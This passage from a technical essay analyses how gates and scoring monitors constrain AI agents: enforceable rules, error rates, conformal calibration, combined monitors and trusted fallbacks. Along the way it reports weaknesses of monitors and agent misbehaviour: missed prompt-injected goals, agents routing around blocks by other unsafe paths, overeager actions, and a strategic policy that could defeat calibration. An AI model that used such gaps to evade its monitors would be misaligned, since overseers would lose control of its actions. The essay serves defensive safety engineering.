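| Monday | 300 to A | 800 | 1,100 | Block |
| Monday | 300 to B | 0 | 300 | Allow |
| Monday | 200 to A | 800 | 1,000 | Allow |
| Monday | 1 to A | 1,000 | 1,001 | Block |
| Tuesday | 300 to A | 0 | 300 | Allow |

The gate counts only payments that took effect, so the blocked transfer of 300 leaves A's counter at 800 and the later transfer of 200 still fits under the cap. The gate has to get the day from a trusted clock, not from the assistant.

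A gate cannot transparently enforce the rule that every payment is eventually confirmed. If the gate blocks the assistant's first payment, it may have altered a run in which the confirmation would have followed, so it is not transparent. If it allows the payment and no confirmation ever comes, the run breaks the rule and the gate cannot take the payment back. Replacing the payment with a different action also alters a permitted run, and replacing it with an equivalent payment leaves the gate with the same problem. Ray uses this rule to show that gates can enforce strictly fewer rules than edit automata, which in theory could hold the payment back.

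A designer can often get part of the benefit from a related safety property. The gate can require confirmation before payment, or refuse a new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed, so that at most one payment is outstanding at a time. One of Schneider's examples has the second form. Once a customer has paid, the seller may do nothing except provide the service. But the seller may still stop acting altogether, and the monitor cannot make it provide the service. Requiring confirmation within three days would turn the original rule into a safety property, but the gate could not enforce it because it cannot stop time from passing.

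### Filters that can complete the task

Safety filters can enforce some liveness properties because they can take actions of their own. Engineers often write such rules in temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026) extends the safety value function to a broad class of these rules. The extended function measures how well the best possible continuation would satisfy the whole rule, so it depends on both the history and the current state.

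Such a filter has to do more than check that the rule can still be satisfied, as a small example in the paper shows. A system has two states, 0 and 1, and each action selects the next state. The rule is to reach state 1 eventually. State 1 is always one step away, so no action rules it out. A policy that always selects 0 would therefore pass the check at every step but never reach state 1. Ray's gate fails in the same way on liveness properties, because no single step breaks the rule.

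To solve this, So and colleagues add a countdown timer to the state, which gives the controller a deadline for satisfying the rule. In their tests on a small drone, a filter for safety alone kept the drone safe but left the rest of the rule unsatisfied, while a filter for the whole rule satisfied all of it.

A filter that guarantees arrival cannot be transparent in Ray's sense, because at some point it has to overrule a policy that has not yet reached the goal but might have reached it later. The method also assumes a deterministic system. The filter must control whatever satisfies the rule, as a drone's filter does when it flies the drone to its destination. An assistant's gate cannot make a supplier confirm a payment, so it cannot enforce a rule that requires the confirmation.

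### Checking rules in advance

A rule that a gate can enforce may still have no effect. Suppose an operator writes "no email after access is revoked", but nothing in the rule set records a revocation. The gate will never block an email under this rule, and the operator may not notice. Operators would benefit from a program that checks, for each rule in a set, whether any run could trigger it.

Ray proves that if the rule language is rich enough, no program can decide for every rule set whether the rules ever fire. Two counters are enough if rules can raise them, lower them and test whether they are zero, because a rule set can then simulate any computer program step by step and fire if and only if that program halts. A method for deciding whether the rules ever fire would therefore also decide whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

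The question becomes decidable in a smaller language where counters only go up, rules compare each counter only with fixed numbers, and each recipient's counter is independent of the others. For a cap of 1,000 euros and payments in whole euros, the checking program has to distinguish only 1,002 values, namely 0 to 1,000 and "more than 1,000". A total that exceeds the cap stays above it, so its exact size no longer matters. The program also needs to consider only one recipient, because a run that exceeds the cap for one recipient still does so after all payments to other recipients are deleted. The program can therefore search a finite number of cases. This may take a long time, but the memory it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the rule set.

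The smaller language covers spending caps, rate limits, login before access and the ban on sending after revocation. It does not cover a rule that compares two running totals, or a budget that refunds replenish, because that budget's counter can go down. A gate can still enforce rules outside the smaller language one action at a time, but the operator loses a checking program that works for all of them.

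### Rules about information

Rules about who may learn what are hard to enforce for another reason. Suppose an assistant reads a confidential salary and later answers an outsider's question with "yes". Whether the answer discloses anything about the salary depends on whether a different salary would have changed the answer. Even a perfect monitor can't determine that from the run that took place.

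Schneider uses information flow as an example of rules that apply to the whole set of possible runs, not to each run separately. Blocking an action can violate such a rule because it removes possible runs. Removing runs never breaks a safety property, but it can let an observer infer a secret from what remains visible.

Gates therefore enforce a stricter rule, such as no messages at all after reading a confidential file. This prevents the disclosure but also stops many harmless messages. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a finer version for agents that run commands on a computer. The system attaches labels such as "public" and "sensitive" to files. It runs each command in a temporary copy of the file system, traces which files and network addresses the command uses, and makes the changes permanent only if the rules permit them. Within a single command, it can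 hold actions back much as an edit automaton does.

In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a company's confidential inventory over the report and tries to upload the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and blocks the second because the copying has made the report sensitive. If a script reads one file and then writes to another, Tether treats the second file as containing data from the first, even if none was passed. This causes some unnecessary blocks but avoids missing any data flows among the files Tether tracks. Developers write the rules in Lean 4, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. They can prove, for instance, that a set of rules never permits network access after the agent has read a sensitive file.

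Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on two benchmarks for coding agents. It blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3 per cent of harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0 per cent on the other. The scope excludes harmful actions that break no rule about data flow, and interactions with databases and background programs that Tether cannot trace. The result is good evidence that Tether enforces its rules, but not that the rules cover everything a user would want to prevent.

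### Rule engines and useful work

AgentSpec and Progent are rule engines that check an agent's tool calls against rules written in advance. Ray classifies AgentSpec as a gate that enforces exactly the safety properties its rules can express, if the engine can check the rules' conditions without error. Progent restricts an agent to the access it needs. In Ray's analysis, Progent's common rules fit the smaller language, so a program could check them in advance.

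Before a gate can enforce an ordinary requirement, someone has to turn it into a formal rule. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, the August 2026 survey, identifies this step as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the correct meaning. A gate would enforce an incorrect translation just as strictly as a correct one. The survey also reports that runtime monitoring reduced unsafe actions by about 65 per cent in one study of household agents. However, it gives the evidence for seven of its nine main claims the lowest certainty rating, because each of those claims rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

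Even correct rules cannot ensure that a policy does good work. In Ray's model, an agent that does nothing never breaks a safety property, so an agent can obey every rule and still leave the invoice unpaid.

Blocking a wrong action sometimes helps an agent find the right one. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested this on a simulated airline's customer service. The airline's tools carried out any correctly formatted request, even if company rules forbade it. In 78 per cent of the failures they observed with GPT-4o mini, a small model, the database ended up wrong without any tool reporting an error. The researchers added four gates that checked each proposed change against the database and gave the agent a reason for any rejection. The share of tasks completed rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent, and a second set of runs showed almost the same gain.

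Nearly all of the improvement came from a gate that checked whether a booking was eligible for cancellation. All 161 of its rejections were correct. Another gate was wrong in about 19 out of 20 of its rejections (5 per cent precision), so a rule that a computer can check exactly may still block mostly legitimate calls. The gates also let a call through if their code crashed, which avoids blocking legitimate requests but removes the guarantee that the call follows the rule.

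The survey reports a much less favourable result from another study of agents that carry out customer transactions. The monitor blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe routes, so in most settings they completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. Agents with gates also failed 58 per cent of the tasks in the airline experiment. When a gate blocks a forbidden action, the agent completes the task only if a permitted route exists and the agent takes it.

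## What a monitor that sometimes errs can promise

Some rules, such as the ban on emailing personal data, take judgment to apply, so a gate that enforces them has to rely on a score. In trusted monitoring, a trusted model gives each action a higher score the more dangerous it looks. The gate stops every action whose score reaches a threshold and lets the rest take effect. Because some scores will be wrong, the gate will let some unsafe actions through and stop some safe ones. Its designer can therefore promise only that failures will be rare, and only under conditions that the designer has to check.

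### Two error rates and a limited reviewer

Write $s$ for the score and $\theta$ for the threshold. Ray describes a scoring monitor by two rates:

$$\beta = P(s < \theta \mid \text{unsafe}), \qquad \alpha = P(s \ge \theta \mid \text{safe}).$$

The miss rate $\beta$ is the share of unsafe actions that the gate lets through, and the false-block rate $\alpha$ is the share of safe actions that it stops. A higher threshold lowers $\alpha$ and raises $\beta$. The pairs of rates at different thresholds form a trade-off curve called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

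Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are unsafe. The scores of safe actions follow a bell curve centred on 0, those of unsafe actions follow one centred on 3.6, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Four thresholds then give these results:

| False-block rate | Miss rate | Safe actions flagged | Unsafe actions flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 999 | 9.9 | 1% |
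| 1% | 10% | 100 | 9.0 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 31% | 10 | 6.9 | 41% |
| 0.01% | 55% | 1 | 4.5 | 82% |

Even with a false-block rate of 1 per cent and a miss rate of 10 per cent, the monitor raises about 100 false flags for every 9 correct ones, because safe actions outnumber unsafe ones by about a thousand to one. A reviewer would have to read about 12 flagged actions, on average, to find one that is unsafe.

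Computer security researchers ran into this problem decades ago. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) considered a small office network that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them caused by intruders. Even if a detector caught every intrusion and had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, only two thirds of its alarms would be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2 per cent would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would react to an alarm. Axelsson assumed the traffic figures, but the conclusion depends only on intrusions being rare.

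If people review the flagged actions, the number they can read determines the threshold. A reviewer who can read 50 of the 10,000 actions should read the 50 with the highest scores, so the threshold is the fiftieth-highest score. In the example, this gives a false-block rate of about 0.4 per cent and a miss rate of about 17 per cent, so the reviewer sees about 8 of the 10 unsafe actions. The designer can then lower the miss rate only by adding reviewers or improving the monitor.

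At least one deployed gate has similar rates. Anthropic reports that the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 17 per cent of 52 real overeager actions. With so few unsafe examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. The same classifier missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data out. A monitor's miss rate therefore depends on the population of unsafe actions used to measure it.

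### The best rule for given information

Suppose a gate on payments can see only whether the supplier is new and whether the account is abroad.

| What the gate sees | Share of unsafe payments | Share of safe payments | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New supplier, foreign account | 60% | 2% | 30 |
| New supplier, domestic account | 30% | 18% | 1.7 |
| Known supplier | 10% | 80% | 0.1 |

The likelihood ratio is the share of unsafe payments that look a certain way divided by the share of safe payments that do. Blocking only new suppliers with foreign accounts gives a miss rate of 40 per cent and a false-block rate of 2 per cent. Blocking all new suppliers lowers the miss rate to 10 per cent but raises the false-block rate to 20 per cent. The gate can also achieve rates in between by also blocking new domestic suppliers at random. If it blocks them half the time, the miss rate is 25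 per cent and the false-block rate is 11 per cent.

The best rule always blocks the kinds of action with the highest ratios first. To prove this, write $p_1(i)$ and $p_0(i)$ for the shares of unsafe and safe actions of kind $i$, and $\varphi(i)$ for the probability that some rule blocks that kind. A likelihood-ratio test $\varphi^*$ blocks every kind whose ratio is above a cutoff $k$ and no kind whose ratio is below it. For every kind,

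$$\big(\varphi^*(i)-\varphi(i)\big)\big(p_1(i)-k\,p_0(i)\big) \ge 0,$$

because $\varphi^*$ blocks at least as often as $\varphi$ where the second bracket is positive and at most as often where it is negative. Adding up over all kinds gives

$$\beta-\beta^* \ge k\,(\alpha^*-\alpha).$$

If the other rule misses no more unsafe actions than the test, it blocks at least as many safe ones. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Ray applies it to gates and points out that it covers every way of processing the same information, including ensembles of judges and software wrapped around them.

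In the bell-curve example, the likelihood ratio rises with the score, so a threshold on the score is the best rule. A model that rates actions from 0 to 100 may not rank them in order of likelihood ratio, in which case there could be a better rule that uses the same information.

More information can improve the best rule available to a monitor. Ray tested this with 123 pairs built from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted text is meant to redirect agents doing office work. The tool call was identical within each pair, but the instruction behind it came from the user in one version and from a tool's output in the other. A judge that saw only the call could do no better than guess. Given the context, a 7-billion-parameter model ranked the unauthorised version as riskier in 97 per cent of pairs, counting ties as half, but a 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 56 per cent.

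A particular model may make little use of extra information, or even do worse with it. When Anthropic also gave its classifier the agent's messages and tool call results, the classifier performed worse on overeager actions.

### Why a good ranking is not enough

Researchers often summarise a monitor by the area under its trade-off curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe action scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The bell-curve monitor has an AUC above 0.99, yet it misses 31 per cent of unsafe actions when limited to blocking one safe action in a thousand. Ray found three judges with AUCs of about 0.81 whose curves differed visibly at low false-block rates, the rates that matter for a gate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites similar evidence from PrefixGuard, an earlier monitor for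 agents that ranked runs well but did not always give usable alerts at low false-alarm rates.

A monitor that ranks cases perfectly can still classify them poorly if its threshold is wrong. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) tested probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. In a new setting, one probe had an AUC of 1.000, but with the threshold from the old setting its balanced accuracy was 50 per cent, no better than chance. Changing the threshold alone raised this to 97 per cent.

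Accepting a model's own verdict is also unsafe. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), two models labelled frames from a driving simulator as safe or unsafe. When the label a model scored higher was taken as its verdict, one model flagged 4.6 per cent of the unsafe frames and the other flagged 39.1 per cent.

### How small miss rates add up

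An agent's task usually takes many actions, and one missed unsafe action can be enough to cause harm. Let $q$ be the chance that a proposed action is unsafe and $H$ the horizon, the number of actions in an episode. An unsafe action gets through at a given step with probability $q\beta$, so the probability that at least one gets through during the episode is

$$1-(1-q\beta)^H.$$

If a monitor misses 5 per cent of unsafe actions and one proposal in a hundred is unsafe, the chance that at least one unsafe action gets through in 20 actions is about 1 per cent. With the same monitor, the chance is 64 per cent if every proposal is unsafe. Longer episodes raise the risk even for a policy that rarely proposes unsafe actions. With one unsafe proposal in a hundred, it reaches about 10 per cent after 200 actions and 63 per cent after 2,000.

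The value of $q$ therefore determines how strict the gate has to be. Suppose a designer wants to keep the risk over 20 actions below 5 per cent. If one proposal in a hundred is unsafe, a miss rate of 25 per cent is enough, and the bell-curve monitor achieves it while blocking fewer than 2 safe actions in a thousand. If every proposal may be unsafe, the miss rate has to fall to about 0.26 per cent, and the same monitor would then block 21 per cent of safe actions.

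The formula, as Ray states it, requires steps to be independent, both in whether each action is unsafe and in what information the gate has about it. The gate must apply the same test every time, and any randomness it uses must be fresh at each step. Blocking an action must also not change what the agent proposes later, but real agents often respond to a refusal by trying something else.

Errors may well be related. A monitor that fails to recognise one harmful transfer may fail on the next 19 for the same reason. If every proposal is unsafe and the misses always occur together, the risk over 20 actions is 5 per cent, not 64. If the misses never occur together, some unsafe action gets through in every episode. Without independence, the designer can rely only on the bound

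$$P(\text{unsafe episode}) \le Hq\beta,$$

which holds because the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities.

### Conformal calibration

In practice, a designer doesn't know the score distributions and has to choose the threshold from examples. Conformal calibration does this without assuming that the scores follow any particular distribution. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) develops a general version, which Ray applies to gates as follows.

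1. Collect $n$ unsafe actions that played no part in building the monitor, and score them.
2. Choose $\delta$, the permitted probability that an unsafe action takes effect during an episode, and divide it by the horizon. This gives a target of $\delta/H$ for the miss rate at each step.
3. For each possible threshold, count the number $m$ of examples that score below it and would get through. Choose the highest threshold for which

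$$\frac{m+1}{n+1} \le \frac{\delta}{H}.$$

4. Keep this threshold fixed when the agent goes to work.

The extra 1 in the numerator is there because the monitor may miss the next unsafe action. Suppose there are 99 examples and the target for each step is 5 per cent. The rule allows four misses among the examples, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. The next unsafe action gets through only if its score is among the lowest five of the 100 scores. If it is equally likely to have any rank, the probability of this is 5 in 100.

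The miss rate at each step is then at most $\delta/H$ on average, so the miss probabilities over $H$ steps add up to at most $\delta$. This holds even if every proposal is unsafe and the errors at different steps depend on one another.

The ranking argument assumes exchangeability, which means that the order of the examples and the new action carries no information, as with cards from one shuffled deck. Only the unsafe actions need to be exchangeable, but the unsafe examples have to match the unsafe actions the agent will actually propose. Examples of misdirected invoices, for instance, can't be used to calibrate a gate for leaked salaries. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) names this assumption as a limitation of the method because real settings may violate it. A policy that chooses its actions strategically can violate it deliberately.

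Conformal calibration also needs enough unsafe examples. With $n$ of them, the lowest miss rate it can guarantee without blocking every action is $1/(n+1)$. A target of $\delta = 5$ per cent for a single action therefore requires at least 19 examples. Spreading the same 5 per cent over 20 actions lowers the target to 0.25 per cent per action and raises the minimum to 399 examples.

Ray's alternative is to calibrate on whole episodes, counting an episode as a failure if any unsafe action in it scores below the threshold. This removes the division by $H$, so 19 episodes can be enough for $\delta = 5$ per cent. But whole episodes must then be exchangeable, including in how often the policy proposes unsafe actions. If none of the 19 episodes contains an unsafe action, the rule permits a threshold so high that the gate never blocks anything, and the bound depends entirely on the policy continuing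 to behave as it did during calibration.

### Guarantees on average

The conformal bound averages over calibration sets as well as new actions, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. A company that calibrates its gate once may have drawn an unlucky set of examples. Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated a program that marks polyps in medical images so that it would miss at most 10 per cent of each polyp's pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 1,000 calibration images, the program missed an average of 9.9 per cent. The standard deviation between splits was 1.1 percentage points, so an individual split could easily exceed the target.

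*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares this guarantee with a stronger one, under which the true error rate stays below the target for all but a small fraction of possible calibration sets. The stronger guarantee requires a more cautious threshold and usually more data. If the threshold is the lowest score among $n$ unsafe examples, the true miss rate exceeds a target $\tau$ with probability $(1-\tau)^n$. To be 95 per cent confident of a miss rate below 5 per cent, a designer needs 59 unsafe examples, compared with 19 for the weaker guarantee. For a target of 0.25 per cent, the number rises from 399 to 1,197.

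Some calibrated monitors limit false alarms rather than misses. *DreamGuard* (2026), a guardrail for agents, sets its threshold using the highest score from each of a set of safe runs. This limits how often it interrupts safe runs, but not how often it misses unsafe ones. Schirmer and colleagues knew of no existing monitoring tool for language models that guaranteed a miss rate, so they tested their own method on step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. It kept the rate of missed errors at the chosen level, but when that level was low, it flagged many correct solutions.

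Calibration cannot improve the score itself. In another of their tests, the gate used scores from a model trained to check each step and caught over 90 per cent of wrong solutions, with a false-alarm rate near 30 per cent. It caught about half when it used the solving model's own confidence as the score.

### Twenty-three judges on one benchmark

Ray tested conformal calibration with real models. Twenty-three judges, including open models, commercial models and dedicated guardrails, scored the same 132 items from AgentDojo. The 97 users' tasks counted as safe, and the 35 goals that an attacker might plant counted as unsafe. The judges' AUC ranged from .660 to .858, and larger models did not consistently rank the items better. Ray then calibrated each judge on half the items and tested it on the other half, for each of 500 random splits.

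At $\delta = .05$ and a horizon of one action, every judge had to block everything, because the method needs 19 unsafe examples and half of the 35 unsafe examples is only 17 or 18. This result is therefore not evidence about the quality of the judges.

At $\delta = .10$, Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google that served as the reference judge, missed 1 per cent of unsafe items but blocked 78 per cent of safe ones. With only 17 or 18 unsafe items for calibration, the rule permits no misses, so the threshold is the lowest score among them. A single planted goal that looks harmless can then lower the threshold to where most ordinary tasks score. At $\delta = .20$, the judge missed 14 per cent of unsafe items, but the true rate could have been as high as 26 per cent.

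The judges saw instruction strings, not full tool calls. They didn't see what the agent had done before or whether an instruction came from the user or from planted text, and some planted goals may be unsafe only because of their source. So the 78 per cent doesn't predict how many safe calls a deployed gate would block.

The same method did much better on 60 tool calls that Ray had assembled, where a 7-billion-parameter model had an AUC of .98. At $\delta = .10$, that model missed about 6 per cent of unsafe calls and blocked only 3 per cent of safe ones. A much smaller model that ranked the calls almost at random met the same target for misses only by blocking every call. A certificate is therefore of little use to a buyer unless it also gives the false-block rate.

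### Combining several monitors

One way to reduce misses is to use two monitors and block an action if either flags it. An unsafe action then gets through only if both miss it. Suppose each monitor has a miss rate of 10 per cent and a false-block rate of 1 per cent. If their errors are independent, the combined rates are 1 per cent and about 2 per cent. If both monitors always miss the same actions, the combined miss rate is still 10 per cent. Ray derives the general bounds. For two monitors with miss rates $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, the combined miss rate satisfies

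$$\max(0,\ \beta_1+\beta_2-1) \le \beta \le \min(\beta_1,\beta_2).$$

The share of unsafe actions that both monitors miss can be anywhere from 0 to 10 per cent for this pair. Testing each monitor separately can't narrow that range, so a designer has to run both on the same unsafe actions and count how often both miss.

A gate can instead block an action only if both monitors flag it, which reduces false blocks but increases misses. Anthropic's classifier works this way. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer, and a second stage reasons at length about whatever the first has flagged. In tests, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of real traffic and missed 6.6 per cent of overeager actions. The two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of real traffic and missed 17 per cent of overeager actions.

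Both stages receive the same transcript, and only the final instruction differs. The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that two stages cannot outperform the best single rule for that transcript, but they can outperform a single stage that falls short of that rule. They also use less compute than reasoning at length about every action.

### How the promise differs from an exact filter's

An exact safety filter keeps the system out of the failure set in every run, for every sequence of proposals. The conformal bound limits only an average over episodes, which can stay within the bound even if the monitor almost always misses one kind of unsafe action. Llama Guard 3, Meta's content-safety classifier, missed 15 per cent of the violations in Ray's assembled set and 46 per cent of AgentDojo's planted goals, with nearly the same false-block rate on both.

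The exact guarantee also doesn't weaken with time. With a monitor that sometimes errs, the risk $1-(1-q\beta)^H$ approaches 1 as the horizon $H$ grows if $q\beta$ is constant and positive, however small. Conformal calibration can hold the risk at $\delta$ for a longer horizon only by lowering the threshold and blocking more safe actions.

A certified miss rate also depends on what counts as "unsafe". If the people who label the calibration examples mark only actions that do immediate harm, the gate can have a very low certified miss rate and still approve the removal that makes the shopping cart's budget impossible to meet.

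A designer can use scores only for the rules that need them. Ray's assistant can then take any number of actions without exceeding its spending cap, and only its emails carry a risk that grows as it sends more.

Exchangeability is an assumption about the policy that an exact filter does not need. When a developer replaces the agent's model, the new one may make different mistakes, and the old examples may no longer represent them. Fresh examples are scarce, because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone has to notice and label it. Anthropic's test set had 52 examples, which could support a target no lower than 1.9 per cent per action. Over 20 actions, that target bounds the risk of an unsafe episode at 38 per cent.

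## Stopping, or handing the action to a trusted policy

Catching an unsafe action prevents harm only if the system stays safe without that action. The error rates in the previous section don't account for this because they count a stopped action as harmless. A gate can respond to a flag by refusing the action and doing nothing, or by letting a policy its operator trusts act instead. Either response can fail even when the flag was correct.

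### When doing nothing is safe

Suppose an assistant writes an email that contains a customer's medical details and addresses it to an outsider. If the gate blocks the email, the user may be annoyed, but the draft stays in a folder and the outsider learns nothing unless a later action sends it.

Stopping an agent halfway through a database migration can cause harm. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's orders from an old database to a new one. The shop's website records new orders, and a separate billing program charges customers for them. The agent has to copy the old orders, switch the website to the new database, switch the billing program and then delete the old database. If the gate refuses every action after the agent switches the website, new orders go into the new database while the billing program still reads the old one. The shop then ships goods without charging for them, and its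 losses grow until someone intervenes.

| Last call that took effect | If nothing more happens | If a rollback script runs |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the old orders | Safe: both programs use the old database | Safe: the script deletes the copy |
| Switch the website | Unsafe: new orders go unbilled | Safe: the script switches the website back and moves the new orders |
| Switch the billing program | Safe: both programs use the new database | Safe: the script switches both programs back and moves the new orders |
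| Delete the old database | Safe if the copy is complete | Impossible without a backup |

Doing nothing is a policy, so the safety filter theorem applies to it. The set $\Omega^0$ consists of the states from which failure never occurs if no further action takes effect. A gate that can only refuse is a safety filter if the system starts in $\Omega^0$ and every action the gate approves leads to a state in $\Omega^0$. Switching the website leads out of this set, so the gate would have to block the migration at that call, while the old arrangement still works. A monitor that looks for suspicious calls would probably approve the switch, because switching is an ordinary part of a migration. If the monitor then flags the next call, refusing that call leaves the shop with unbilled orders.

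A designer can sometimes change the system so that stopping becomes safe. If both programs read the database's address from one settings file, the agent can switch them with a single write, with no dangerous state in between. Similarly, a database transaction groups several changes to the database's own records so that they take effect together or not at all. A gate can therefore refuse a call partway through a transaction without leaving the records half changed.

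### Keeping a recovery available

Where stopping isn't safe, the gate needs a fallback that can act. Aerospace engineers call safety filters of this kind run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) calls the policy that normally controls the system the primary controller and the fallback the backup controller. The primary controller may be a human pilot or a neural network that nobody can fully verify, so engineers focus on verifying the monitor and the backup.

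As in any safety filter, the monitor approves an action only if the backup could still recover afterwards. The recovery has to end in a state where the system can safely remain. A car can stop in a safe place, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so its backup may fly to a safe holding circle. A spacecraft's equivalent is a safe orbit.

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System is one example. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

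This system keeps computing the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began at that moment, and compares it with a terrain map plus a safety buffer. It takes over when that path would enter the buffer. A pilot can therefore dive steeply towards a hillside as long as a pull-up would still clear the buffer.

The engineers had to decide how late the system should act. They measured this by the time available, which is zero if the recovery would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The engineers used these flights to set a design criterion of 1.5 seconds. If the system acts with less than 1.5 seconds available, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the engineers don't count the intervention as a nuisance. One pilot thought a single unnecessary pull-up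 would make pilots switch the system off.

The system's requirements ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. The system doesn't act during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre, or when a part it depends on has failed. Pilots can also interrupt the recovery or turn the system off. This design suits a pilot who wants to survive, but an operator who doesn't trust the primary controller can't let that controller turn the safety system off.

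Some recoveries need preparation. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reactive methods, which switch to a fallback after the vehicle has detected a hazard, from proactive methods, which keep several responses possible while the hazard is still uncertain. In the paper's highway example, a car in the next lane may or may not cut in. A reactive planner drives on and makes a cautious stop once it detects the cut-in. A proactive planner chooses a path from which it can still respond to either outcome, and commits later. For the database migration, the proactive measure is to make a backup and test it before deleting anything. A gate can enforce this by refusing the deletion until a tested backup exists.

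Zheng and colleagues also find that methods for physical hazards typically come with formal guarantees, while methods for unfamiliar situations or hazards that depend on meaning rely heavily on empirical tests. Many hazards of office agents depend on meaning. For example, whether a database is safe to delete depends on what other people use it for.

### How often a filter has to intervene

A cautious backup check can stop the primary controller from finishing its task. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three filters that use a backup policy but differ in when that policy must work.

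A backup barrier function keeps the system in states from which a backup controller would work if it started immediately. It adjusts the primary controller's command and never hands control to the backup. Model predictive shielding requires that the backup would work if it started after the next update, which was a tenth of a second later in one of the tests.

The third filter, gatekeeper, simulates the primary controller over a longer period and looks for the latest time at which the backup could safely take over:

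$$T^\star = \max\{\,T \in [0,T_H] : \text{the primary controller for time } T \text{, then the backup, is safe}\,\}.$$

Gatekeeper passes the command if $T^\star$ is greater than zero. Model predictive shielding approves a command only if switching after one update is safe, and gatekeeper also checks that switching time. In any state, gatekeeper therefore approves every command that model predictive shielding approves, and sometimes more. Kim and colleagues prove a similar result for backup barrier functions, except at the edge of the region where those functions leave the command unchanged.

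The researchers tested the filters in two simulations. In one, a robot had to drive down a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through at twice the robot's top speed. The backup policy was to hide in a pocket in the wall. In the other, a car drove along a clear lane, and its backup policy was to change to an empty lane beyond a moving obstacle.

| Filter | Time spent intervening, hallway | Reached the end of the hallway | Time spent intervening, highway |
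|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier function | 71.2% | No | 39.2% |
| Model predictive shielding | 44.7% | No | 32.5% |
| gatekeeper | 12.5% | Yes | 0% |

The robot returned to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached if it used the backup barrier function or model predictive shielding, but with gatekeeper it hid once, left when it could still retreat later, and reached the goal. The figures are averages over five trials in each scenario. One of the researchers, Dimitra Panagou, also helped develop gatekeeper. Gatekeeper's advantage depends on the scenario, so the size of the gap in these two tests may not be typical.

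The difference matters for the migration if the shop has no rollback script. Model predictive shielding would then block the call that switches the website, because no safe fallback exists immediately afterwards. A gate that works like gatekeeper could approve it, because the next planned call switches the billing program, after which doing nothing is safe. But the agent must then make that call. A filter can simulate a robot's controller, whereas a language model may propose a different call from the one the gate predicted. The gate would therefore have to take both calls from the agent at once, check them and execute them itself. The guarantee would then hold for any policy, provided that both calls work as the gate's model predicts.

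### A trusted model as the fallback

In defer-to-trusted, the trusted model reads the task and the record so far, then replaces the flagged action with its own. The untrusted policy then continues until the next flag. The trusted model is usually less capable, since otherwise it could do the whole task itself. Compared with refusal, deferring keeps the work going and allows repairs. If a flag stops the migration halfway, the trusted model could switch the website back or finish switching the billing program.

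But "trusted" describes a model's intentions, not its abilities. Suppose the agent deletes the old database before it switches the billing program, and the copy turns out to be incomplete. The monitor approves the deletion, because migrations normally include one, and flags a later call. By the time the trusted model takes over, the records missing from the copy no longer exist, and the model may fail to restore them even if it does everything a careful engineer would do.

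A backup controller avoids this problem because the monitor checks in advance that recovery is possible. For defer-to-trusted to give the same guarantee, the gate would need to know the set $\Omega^T$ of states from which the trusted model would avoid failure if it had control from then on, and approve an action only if the next state were in that set. A score for how dangerous the current action looks doesn't test whether the next state is in $\Omega^T$. The untrusted policy can leave $\Omega^T$ through a call that looks harmless, and recovery may no longer be possible when a later call is flagged.

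The miss rate alone therefore understates the risk. Let $\beta$ be the miss rate and $r$ the probability that the trusted model keeps the system safe after a flag on an unsafe action. If every missed unsafe action causes harm, an unsafe proposal leads to harm with probability

$$\beta + (1-\beta)(1-r).$$

If the monitor misses 5 per cent of unsafe actions and the trusted model recovers in 80 per cent of the cases the monitor catches, 24 per cent of unsafe actions still lead to failure. A perfect monitor would only reduce this to 20 per cent. For the unsent email, $r$ is 1, so the failure rate is just the monitor's 5 per cent miss rate.

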